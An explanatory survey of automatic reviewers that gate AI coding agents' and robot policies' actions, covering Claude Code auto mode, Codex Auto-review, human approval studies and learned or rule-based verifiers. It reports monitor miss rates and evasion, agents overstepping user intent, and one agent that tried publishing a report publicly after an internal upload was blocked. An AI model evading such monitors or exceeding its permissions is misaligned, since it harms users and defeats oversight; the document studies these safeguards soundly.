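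Anthropic suggests that the reviewer did worse with the hidden material put back because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's own account more influence. When the engineers also hid the user's messages and left only the commands, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The version they chose therefore misses some dangerous actions in exchange for fewer false blocks. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, this version also can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

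Other companies give their reviewers more information. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results and the messages the agent shows to the user, but not the agent's private reasoning, and it can look things up without changing anything. Cursor's reviewer can open files in the project, because whether a command that runs a script is safe can depend on what the script contains. Each company tested its own design on its own data, so the published figures don't show which design is best.

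### The March tests

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| Reviewer | False blocks, ordinary actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, invented leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

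The second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks but let through roughly two and a half to three times as many dangerous actions.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

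Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number." In most of the misses its engineers examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The engineers tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to correct this, but the drawbacks of every fix they found outweighed its benefits.

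Independent tests on harder cases were less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deliberately ambiguous requests and found that 81% of unsafe actions got through. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on another company's model and found harm in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% with no approval step.

Anthropic says whether 17% is acceptable depends on what the reviewer replaces. It considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for people who read every prompt carefully. This leaves open how carefully a typical user reads the prompts.

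### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August announcement describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

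The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other numbers in the table follow from that.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, because the human check approved nearly everything.

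The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the misses. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their everyday work, or they may not have understood the commands.

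They may also not have cared, since the code wasn't theirs and an approved mistake wouldn't have hurt them. A developer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read the prompt and knows things that help spot a mistake, such as which server is live and which is for testing. The 13.6% may therefore understate how well developers protect their own projects, though we can't tell from the study by how much.

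The choice of commands affects the result for auto mode too. In the March tests, the reviewer was good at recognizing danger but weaker at judging consent. A plainly dangerous command that the user never requested mainly tests the first skill, so auto mode's 89% may not carry over to commands that are dangerous only because of what the user meant. The testers' failures are more likely to carry over, because someone who approves an obviously dangerous command is unlikely to have caught a subtle one. The announcement gives no false-block rate for auto mode or the testers in this experiment. The 0.4% rate from March suggests that auto mode doesn't achieve its results by blocking everything, but that rate was measured on an earlier version.

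In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that an automatic reviewer is better than constant requests for approval. Willison also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims, and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

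### Real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode as people worked on their own projects. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

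Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level the company tested.

This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Anthropic's documentation now recommends manual approval for "sensitive work, unfamiliar code". If users were already choosing that way in the spring, the manual group would have contained riskier work, and its figure would be higher even if both kinds of approval worked equally well. Another difference may favour manual approval, because auto mode lets an agent work for longer without a break, and a longer session has more chances for something to go wrong.

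Both percentages also refer only to flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't include the share of sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would have been equally common in both modes. If it flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than it looks. The result fits the company's claim that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval, but it doesn't show how much safer.

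### Apollo Research's retest

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks looking for gaps in auto mode. Its researchers inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Three sets of cases covered a broad range of failures, data leaks and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the cases that auto mode had missed, with recommendations, and withheld others.

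Anthropic then changed the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. For example, the reviewer now sees which unsaved changes exist before a command that could discard them, and whether the destination is public or private before the agent uploads code. This is consistent with the earlier decision to hide tool results, because the agent or an attacker can easily shape the agent's explanations and the contents of web pages, whereas the state of the project is a fact that a program can look up.

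On the cases that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over all the cases, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic argues that the improvement on unseen cases shows the changes work more generally. This is fair, because the engineers couldn't have adjusted the reviewer to cases they didn't have. The announcement doesn't report whether false blocks also rose. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the cases to find weaknesses.

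Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic carried out its recommendations, but gives no miss rates. It also lists questions the exercise raised for anyone building such a reviewer. One is when to block a risky change. Blocking it when the agent writes it may be too early, because no harm has happened yet, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves fewer chances to stop it. Another is what counts as a user's permission during a task that runs for days.

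### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach. By default, the agent can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. It needs approval for anything beyond these limits. When Auto-review is on, approval requests go to a second Codex agent instead of the user, but the limits stay the same.

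Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer should decide whether an action runs, because OpenAI optimizes the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat the sandbox boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to judge the one action. It considers the action's likely effect and what the user wanted, so it may approve something risky if the user explicitly asked for it.

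Figures from OpenAI's internal use illustrate the result. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, who was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

These figures measure convenience, and a reviewer that approved everything would have interrupted nobody. Even the 99.1% approval rate that OpenAI reports for requests to leave the sandbox is hard to interpret as accuracy, because the researchers measured it against requests that users had approved. If users approve without reading, as the argument for Auto-review assumes, their approvals don't reliably show which actions were acceptable.

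The researchers measured safety on cases that the reviewer should deny. They report recall, the percentage of these cases that the reviewer denied (100% minus the miss rate).

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Invented overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Invented actions caused by an attacker's instructions: leaks, uploads and running outside code | 99.3% |
| The same test with deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
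| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a test for reviewers of agents | 96.1% |

The last test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a run counts as caught if the reviewer would have rejected even one action in it. The drop from 99.3% to 90.2% matters more for everyday use, since wrongly deleting a folder can do as much harm as a leak. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review let most of these cases through because they weren't serious enough to reject, and that the researchers often agreed with its decisions.

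OpenAI's Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%, but these figures don't show that Auto-review is the better reviewer, because OpenAI invented its cases while Anthropic's came from real sessions. OpenAI also doesn't report how many of its cases people would have stopped.

The company says that Auto-review does not guarantee security and should not replace a good sandbox or other monitoring. A model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. In tests, attackers have gotten harmful actions past both companies' reviewers.

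### Recovery after a block

When a person refuses a request, the agent usually waits for new instructions. If it also waited after every block by an automatic reviewer, an agent working overnight might stop at its first false alarm, and the reviewer would be much less useful. Both companies therefore send the reason for the block back to the agent and let it try again. In Codex, the agent must not seek the same result by another route. It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and if it can't find one, it has to stop and ask.

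OpenAI found that its agent recovers from more than half of denials, and Cursor's figures are consistent with this. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, but only about 7% of chats include an interruption for the user, even though a single chat may contain many actions. When the agent recovers, a false block leads to one more attempt instead of a halted session, so designers can make the reviewer stricter.

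Recovery is also risky, because an agent looking for another way to finish its task may do something it shouldn't. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the second attempt. A block can also lead an agent to look for a workaround, so its next action needs at least as much scrutiny as the blocked one. This is one reason to limit repeated blocks. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, and OpenAI also monitors for attempts to game the reviewer.

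If Auto-review wrongly denies an action, a Codex user can approve that exact action for one retry. Auto-review still checks the retry and can refuse it if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Better ways to ask people

The August experiment tested a weak form of human approval, in which people judged one command at a time among dozens of others. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. It also cites Anthropic's report that a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. Companies could ask for approval less often and explain each request more fully without handing the decision to a model.

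People seem to pay more attention when they have something concrete to check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve several of the riskiest kinds of action without scrutiny. This is only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to scrutinize risky actions.

Human approval did much better in an experiment with a different kind of user. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands, such as emails and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and the third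 set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who approved every action blocked roughly 60% of the oversteps, and the group with model review blocked roughly 54%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with rules blocked only about 40%. These participants could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved most of the agent's requests. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group.

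Sixty percent is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, and differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, which described everyday actions rather than shell commands. More than a third of the actions were oversteps, so participants had reason to stay alert. A developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears, and rewording the prompt doesn't change how rare dangerous commands are.

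An automatic reviewer could help with this problem by leaving people fewer decisions. Even in auto mode, Claude Code asks for approval before certain deletions of important folders, and Anthropic advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A user who gets three questions instead of 720 has time to read them, but neither company's published tests measured whether users read them.

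## The case for reviewers trained on the policy's own results

When GPT-4 reviewed a traffic policy's choices, it relied on general knowledge and written instructions, with no record of how that policy's similar choices had turned out. For a robot arm, such a record may be more useful than general knowledge. A vision-language model can infer that a can of soup is supposed to end up in the basket, but text from the internet contains little information about whether a particular gripper, approaching from a particular angle, will hold the can. Whether it holds also depends on the policy's tendencies, such as closing the gripper too early.

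According to a third view, the reviewer should learn from the policy's past runs to estimate whether that policy will succeed after a given action. A program can often record whether each run succeeded or failed, without anyone labelling individual movements. The resulting reviewer can be small and fast, and it doesn't have to be a language model.

### Learning from demonstrations

An early version of the idea learned from demonstrations. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) noticed that a general-purpose robot policy often attempted the right action but performed it imprecisely. It gripped a slippery toy pepper at a bad point, or dropped a mushroom just before reaching the cloth. Their method, V-GPS, samples several actions from the policy and ranks them with a value function, an estimate of success like the one SayCan used for whole skills. They trained the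 value function on about 175,000 recorded robot episodes, marking the last three steps of each as success. They report that the same value function improved five policies, with an 82% improvement on real-robot tasks.

RoboMonkey, which followed in 2025, derives artificial pairs of better and worse actions from expert demonstrations and trains a vision-language model to pick the better one. Both methods teach a reviewer what good movements look like, but not how the policy under review tends to fail.

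### How HDH learns from 100 runs

HDH, the system in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026), learns from those failures. Its policy, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model that plans ten small movements at a time and carries out the first eight before planning again. HDH estimates

*Q*(*x*, *U*) = probability that the run ends in success, given *x* and *U*

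where *U* is the proposed eight movements and *x* is what the reviewer knows about the situation. The definition assumes that the policy acts without a reviewer afterwards. If the estimates were exact, always choosing the candidate with the higher *Q* could never lower the success rate. Learned estimates come with no such guarantee.

To collect training data, the researchers let the policy attempt each task 100 times without a reviewer. They used 80 of these runs for training and 20 to monitor progress. They labeled every decision a success or a failure according to how its run ended. These labels are crude, because a perfect grasp counts as a failure if the robot drops the object a minute later. The method relies on such errors averaging out.

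The reviewer runs the camera images through the policy's own image network in a separate pass, then combines the features with the arm's position and the proposed movements. A version without memory, HDM, has about 481,000 trainable parameters. The full version, HDH, has about 845,000 because it also summarises up to three earlier decisions, which can help it recognise that the robot has already placed one object or keeps repeating a failed attempt. Both are thousands of times smaller than a typical language model.

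At each decision, the policy generates two candidate actions and the robot executes the one with the higher score. HDH always picks an action, whereas some robot monitors, such as Sentinel, predict that a run is failing without indicating what to do instead.

### HDH in simulation

The researchers tested HDH on four simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. For comparison, they had GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra choose between two candidate movements from the same policy. These models received the instruction, camera images, the robot's state, recent history and the numbers describing each movement. If a model gave no usable answer after two retries, the robot executed the first candidate.

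| What chose the movement | Average success | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 78.8% | 681 ms |
| Random choice between two candidates | 77.5% | 692 ms |
| HDM, without history | 80.3% | 716 ms |
| HDH | 82.3% | 718 ms |
| GPT-6 Astra | No higher than HDH | 7,403 ms |
| GPT-5 | No higher than HDH | 27,674 ms |

The gain of 3.5 points over the policy alone is small enough to be chance. Each rate comes from 600 episodes, so if we treat the episodes as independent, the standard error of the difference is

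√(0.788 × 0.212 / 600 + 0.823 × 0.177 / 600) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. The 95% range for the gain runs from about −1 to 8 points.

The random-choice test helps a little, because picking at random between two samples from a policy produces the same mix of actions as taking one sample. The 78.8% and 77.5% figures are therefore two measurements of the same thing, and combining them puts HDH's gain at about 4.2 points, with a range from just above zero to 8. HDH probably helped in simulation, but perhaps by very little. The extra two points that HDH gained from its memory are within the margin of error.

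The comparison with general models is even weaker evidence about accuracy. GPT-5 was so slow that the researchers gave it only 60 episodes. If its true success rate is near 80%, the rate measured over so few episodes could easily be off by ten points in either direction, so GPT-5 may be better or worse than HDH. Both GPT models also had to interpret lists of coordinates, which is probably not the best way to use a model trained mostly on text and images.

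HDH is clearly faster than GPT-6 Astra. It adds 37 milliseconds to each decision, including some time for generating the second candidate, while GPT-6 Astra adds almost seven seconds. On the real robot in the same study, eight movements take about half a second. A 40-second attempt involves up to 75 decisions, so with GPT-6 Astra it could take more than nine minutes. The measured times include the simulator and, for the GPT models, the network connection, but a faster connection would be unlikely to make GPT-6 Astra ten times faster.

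### HDH on a real robot

The evidence from a real arm is stronger. The researchers ran each task 50 times with the policy alone and 50 times with HDH.

| Task | Policy alone | With HDH |
|---|---|---|
| Put a soft toy on a plate | 64% | 94% |
| Take a cube out of a drawer and close it | 38% | 52% |
| Put a strawberry in a closet and close the door | 32% | 56% |
| Average | 44.7% | 67.3% |

The average gain of 22.6 points is far too large to be chance, though the gain on the drawer task alone could be. When the toy started far from the gripper, the policy sometimes closed the gripper before reaching the toy, but with HDH the arm kept moving. Closing the gripper too early is the kind of error that a reviewer can learn to recognize from a policy's record.

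It isn't clear why HDH helped so much more here than in simulation. The policy failed more often on the real robot, which left more room for improvement, but HDH also prevented a larger share of the failures, about 40% compared with about 17% in simulation. The researchers did not test random choice or a GPT model on the real arm, so the experiment shows that HDH beat having no reviewer but does not show whether it would beat a general model.

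### One reviewer for many tasks

HDH needs a separate reviewer for each task, trained on that task's runs, which would be a serious drawback for a household robot with hundreds of jobs. *DiVeR* avoids this by training a single reviewer for all the tasks in a benchmark. It also learns from final outcomes, but it doesn't give every decision equal weight. Choosing between the policy's candidates hardly matters while an arm moves through empty space, because they are nearly identical, but just before a grasp they differ more and a small error can ruin the run.

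To find these moments, the researchers sample several actions from the policy at each step and measure how much the policy's internal representations of them vary. They standardise this spread *u* within each run and weight each training example by

*w* = exp(*βũ*)

where *ũ* is the standardised spread and *β* sets how strongly the training favours moments of disagreement. Disagreement is only a stand-in for importance, since a policy can be confidently wrong.

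On 18 simulated kitchen tasks, π0.5's success rate rose from 43.1% to 54.7% when the reviewer chose among 16 candidate actions. Choosing at random gave 44.1%, so the extra candidates alone made almost no difference. When the same reviewer was trained with equal weights, the success rate was 50.6%.

The researchers also tested RoboMeter, a vision-language model trained to judge robots' progress, on simulated results of each candidate. It reached 50.1% and took 0.743 seconds, compared with 0.001 seconds for *DiVeR*'s reviewer. The equally weighted reviewer scored almost the same as RoboMeter, so learning from the policy's outcomes was not enough by itself to beat RoboMeter in this test. With the weighting, the full method led by 4.6 points, but that lead could be chance because each run had only 360 test episodes.

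On a real robot arm, *DiVeR* raised success from 58.3% to 71.9% over four tasks with 24 trials each. That gain is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce, but it is in the same direction as HDH's.

### Does training make the difference?

A fairer test of training would keep the model the same and change only what it has learned. Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) did this with a system called VEGAS in *Think Twice, Act Once*. Its simulated household robot chooses high-level actions such as "pick up the apple", and the simulator carries out the movements. The policy and the reviewer both start from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. The researchers trained the policy on successful runs and the reviewer on correct and incorrect actions with explanations.

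At each step, the policy suggests 16 actions and gives its reasons. The reviewer examines each action five times, each time writing out its reasoning and then answering yes or no. The robot executes the action with the most yes answers.

| System | Success on LangR | Success on EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 65% | 44% |
| With the untrained model as reviewer | 64% | 44% |
| With the trained reviewer | 71% | 49% |

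LangR and EB-ALFRED are sets of household tasks that differ from the training tasks. For example, an instruction may describe a banana as "a yellow curved fruit". The trained reviewer helped most with long tasks, and success on LangR tasks with several objects rose from 25% to 34%. But on EB-ALFRED tasks that depend on an object's appearance, success fell from 48% to 41%. Another small model, Gemma-3-4B, showed the same pattern on EB-ALFRED: it gained nothing from an untrained reviewer and three points from a trained one.

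The experiment shows that training made a useless reviewer useful, but the untrained reviewer had only three or four billion parameters. A much larger general model might have done well without this training. One such model, OpenAI's o3, was used to create the training data. It wrote plausible mistakes into successful runs, such as fetching the wrong object or trying to use a microwave without opening it, and wrote the explanations that the reviewer learned from.

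VEGAS only partly supports training reviewers on the policy's own results. Its reviewer learned from imagined failures instead, yet it improved policies it had never encountered. It raised the success rate of a Qwen model more than twenty times its size from 30% to 38% on EB-ALFRED. Different policies apparently make enough of the same high-level mistakes for one reviewer to recognise them.

All of these systems also depend on the policy proposing at least one good action. Singhi and colleagues used o3 to judge how often this happened on LangR. At least one action was correct 68% of the time with two candidates and 89% of the time with ten. Evaluating more candidates takes longer, but less than proportionally, because computers can evaluate them in parallel. VEGAS took 8 seconds per decision with 96 model calls, compared with 3 seconds for a single call. That delay may be acceptable for deciding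 which room to search, but not for controlling a grasp.

### A general model that answers once

The slowest part of review by a general model is querying the model again at every step. VERITAS, the system Zhang and Shah (2026) present in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, queries a vision-language model only at the start. From the first camera image, the model identifies the object to move and proposes a path of points for the gripper to pass through. From then on, a simple program predicts where each candidate action would take the gripper and measures how far that is from the path. The robot executes the closest candidate. Each check takes less than a millisecond.

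This reviewer had no training on robot results, but it beat V-GPS in every simulated and real task. It improved on the policy alone by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots (apparently percentage points). Several other designs, including one with hand-written rules for the stages of a task, also beat V-GPS on average in simulation.

In VERITAS, a rough path from a model with good general knowledge was more useful than V-GPS, a value function trained on a large collection of robot data. This is the best evidence here against the claim that a reviewer has to learn from past runs. But V-GPS had learned mainly from demonstrations rather than from the failures of the policy it reviewed, so the result doesn't show how VERITAS would compare with HDH or *DiVeR*, which did learn from such failures.

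One weakness of VERITAS is that if someone moves the cup after the model has drawn the path, the path still leads to the old position. A path in a camera image also gives little information about how hard to grip or when to let go.

Someone with a stock of past runs could use them to retrain the policy rather than to train a reviewer. In the same study, Zhang and Shah collected 656 successful simulated runs made with VERITAS and trained the original policy further on them. Without any reviewer, the retrained policy did 9.7% better than the original, about three quarters of the gain from using VERITAS during the task. On the hardest task, stacking blocks, success rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. Retraining removes the need to review each decision, but it requires access to the policy's weights and may disrupt its other skills. Zhang and Shah's retraining also used only successful runs, whereas HDH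 learns from failures too.

### Predicting harm early enough to avoid it

Preventing damage is a different task from choosing the most promising action. A reviewer has to recognise when damage is about to become unavoidable and choose a safer action instead. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a reviewer called ReGuard to do both.

The method starts with a margin *ℓ*(*s*), which measures how far a situation *s* is from failure. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or the edge of the road. A negative margin means that failure has already happened. The safety of a proposed action *a* is then

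*Q*(*z*, *a*) = the largest achievable value of min *ℓ*(*s*ₜ) after taking *a*

where *z* is the reviewer's information and the minimum covers all future times *t*. In words, *Q* is the smallest margin the car would ever have if it took action *a* and then did everything possible to stay safe. If *Q* is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes the action with the highest *Q*.

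HDH's score depends on what the policy will probably do next, while ReGuard's depends on what the best recovery could still achieve, so ReGuard can protect different policies. ReGuard learns by trial and error in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. The researchers built it from a language model with one billion parameters, which reads a text description of the scene.

In the main test, a simulated car drives at constant speed and can only steer left or right or go straight. The table shows how often the car reached its goal when each model steered alone, and how well each model judged proposed actions. An action counts as safe if the model's own steering could avoid a crash afterwards.

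| Model | Reached the goal | Safe actions judged unsafe | Unsafe actions judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 5% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 48% | 42% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 1% | 44% |

A version with exact data on the car's position reached the goal 85.2% of the time. ReGuard came fairly close, but the much larger general models did not. GPT-5 considered almost everything unsafe and Llama considered almost everything safe, so neither could have served as a reviewer. These results don't settle what a general model can do, because GPT-5 had almost no time to reason and newer models are much stronger. GPT-4o was wrong about nearly every action, safe or unsafe, which is worse than guessing and suggests a problem with the question or with how the researchers read its answers.

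ReGuard's miss rate is high, at 44%. Pandya and colleagues explain that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover, so it lets the car get into situations that it can't steer out of.

The researchers then let three small language models drive and had ReGuard intervene only when it predicted a failure. ReGuard produced the highest success rate with all three, although it had trained with only one of them. They compared it with a monitor trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This monitor kept crashes rare by stopping the simulation at the first sign of danger, which isn't an option for a real car at speed, and it got no more cars to their goal.

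In the most informative comparison, the researchers paired that monitor with a good fallback, a steering policy that reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it drove alone, which was better than ReGuard. The pair still did little better than the monitor by itself. An alarm that predicts only the next action may come too late for the car to turn away. A reviewer that hands control to a fallback therefore has to account for how much time the fallback needs.

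In another test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver, played by a language model. The advice raised the share of successful drives from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers supplied the correct direction to steer, so this mainly tested whether ReGuard could phrase advice persuasively.

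### Shopping on a budget

Training on outcomes adds less in the shopping test. An agent starts with a full online cart and must bring the total under $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. In one example, the cart held seven items worth $469.89. An untrained Llama model removed several cheap items but kept one costing $101.99, and ended at $118.98. ReGuard planned ahead and ended at $40.94.

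ReGuard met the budget in 87.5% of cases, as did GPT-4o, which had done very badly at driving. The untrained Llama models met it in 50% to 62.5%. There were only eight starting carts, so ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded on seven, and the Llama models each succeeded on four or five. A program that removed the five most expensive items would probably have done as well as any of them.

Pandya and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did well because much of its training text came from the web, where shopping is common. This fits the rest of the evidence, in which general models seem most useful as reviewers on tasks that people have written a lot about. Training on outcomes seems to matter most where success depends on distances, timing and the behaviour of one particular machine.

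### Failures outside the record

Supporters of general models reply that a trained reviewer can recognise only the kinds of failure it was trained on. HDH's reviewers don't read the user's instruction, so one trained on putting a bowl in the bottom drawer might favour that drawer even when the user now wants the bowl in the top one. ReGuard reads text, but it learned one definition of failure and has to be retrained if that definition changes, whereas Pang and colleagues could change their traffic reviewer's priorities by editing its prompt.

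Failures also become harder to collect as policies improve. HDH's simulated policy failed in about one run in five, so 100 runs produced about 20 failures. If it failed once in 1,000 runs, collecting 20 failures would take about 20,000 runs. Saunders and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained their Blocker on human decisions. Nobody would want to collect real examples of dangerous failures, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent lack a simulator realistic enough to use instead.

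Trained reviewers can still be useful outside their record. *DiVeR* trained a reviewer on one kind of kitchen task, such as opening and closing things, and found that it transferred well to held-out tasks of other kinds, such as picking up objects. VEGAS improved results on instructions and combinations of tasks that its training had not included. Still, these were variations on household jobs in familiar simulators. A child's hand in the drawer would be a different kind of novelty, one that a general model's training text has at least covered.

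General models may also be better reviewers than a simple request for a verdict suggests. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a method that needs no extra training. A language model asked to score an action normally returns a single number, so two similar candidates often tie. The method instead uses the probability that the model assigns to every possible score *k*:

score = Σ *k* · *p*(*k*)

If the model assigns a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.4. Another candidate with the probabilities reversed gets 7.6 and ranks higher, although a single-number answer might have been 7 or 8 for either. The framework achieved state-of-the-art results across coding, robotics and medical tasks, including 87.4% on RoboRewardBench and 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, a coding test. Those scores don't reflect whether a reviewer can answer before a moving robot arm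 needs its next instruction.

Its first author, Jacky Kwok, also led the work on RoboMonkey and has continued to develop trained reviewers. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer to judge how well an action matches an instruction. Using the instruction in this way avoids one of HDH's main limits. The team reports improvements of up to 45% on real robots, and larger gains from adding review than from giving the policy more initial training.

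A general model can also supply failures that are missing from the record, as o3 did for VEGAS. When Singhi and colleagues replaced o3 with a model of eight billion parameters, success on LangR fell only from 71% to 69%. The approach suits mistakes that are easy to describe, such as picking up a sponge instead of a ball. It is less likely to reproduce exactly when a particular robot closes its gripper too soon, which HDH could learn only from that robot's own failures.

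## The case for fixed rules as the final check

Trained reviewers and general language models both let some bad actions through. A 1% miss rate sounds low, but if an agent proposes 100 bad actions and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker can improve the odds of getting past a language model reviewer by trying again. The fourth view is therefore that the final check should be a component simple enough for engineers to specify exactly and test thoroughly. A language model may still propose or review actions, but it can't override that component.

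In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, written when Anthropic released its automatic reviewer, Willison (2026) distrusts AI-based protection against planted instructions because it is "non-deterministic by nature", and prefers a sandbox that limits file and network access. The main advantage of a short, fixed rule is that people can work out beforehand how it will treat every possible input, which nobody can do for a network with billions of parameters. Determinism alone is not enough, since a program can give the same wrong answer every time.

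### Shielding a water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions, for a policy that learns by trial and error. Engineers supply a model of how the surroundings can respond to each action, and a safety property, a precise statement that something bad never happens. A program then computes the shield.

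One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A policy opens and closes the inlet valve with the goal of saving heating energy. In the model of the tank, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or not. The safety property requires that the tank never overflows or runs dry, and that the valve keeps each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

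Suppose the tank contains 97 litres and the policy proposes opening the valve. A check that covered only the next second would allow this, because the level could reach only 99 litres. But the valve would then have to stay open, and a second later the level could be 101. The shield covers all three seconds. Opening the valve can add up to 3 × 2 = 6 litres in that time, so the shield blocks it above 93 litres. Closing the valve can lower the level by up to 3 × 1 = 3 litres, so the shield blocks that below 4 litres.

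| Level | Valve | Policy proposes | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 litres | Closed for 10 seconds | Open | Allows it |
| 95 litres | Closed for 10 seconds | Open | Keeps the valve closed |
| 3 litres | Open for 10 seconds | Close | Keeps the valve open |
| 60 litres | Open for 1 second | Close | Keeps the valve open |

For more complicated systems, the program treats the problem as a game against the surroundings. It starts with all the states that don't yet break the safety property. It then discards any state in which every available action could lead out of the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to discard. The remaining set, *W*, contains the states from which the system can stay safe indefinitely, even if the surroundings always respond in the worst way the model permits. In a state *s*, the shield allows an action *a* only if

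every state that can follow *s* and *a* is in *W*

The game for the tank has 602 states, because each state includes both the water level and how long the valve has kept its setting. Computing the shield took less than a second.

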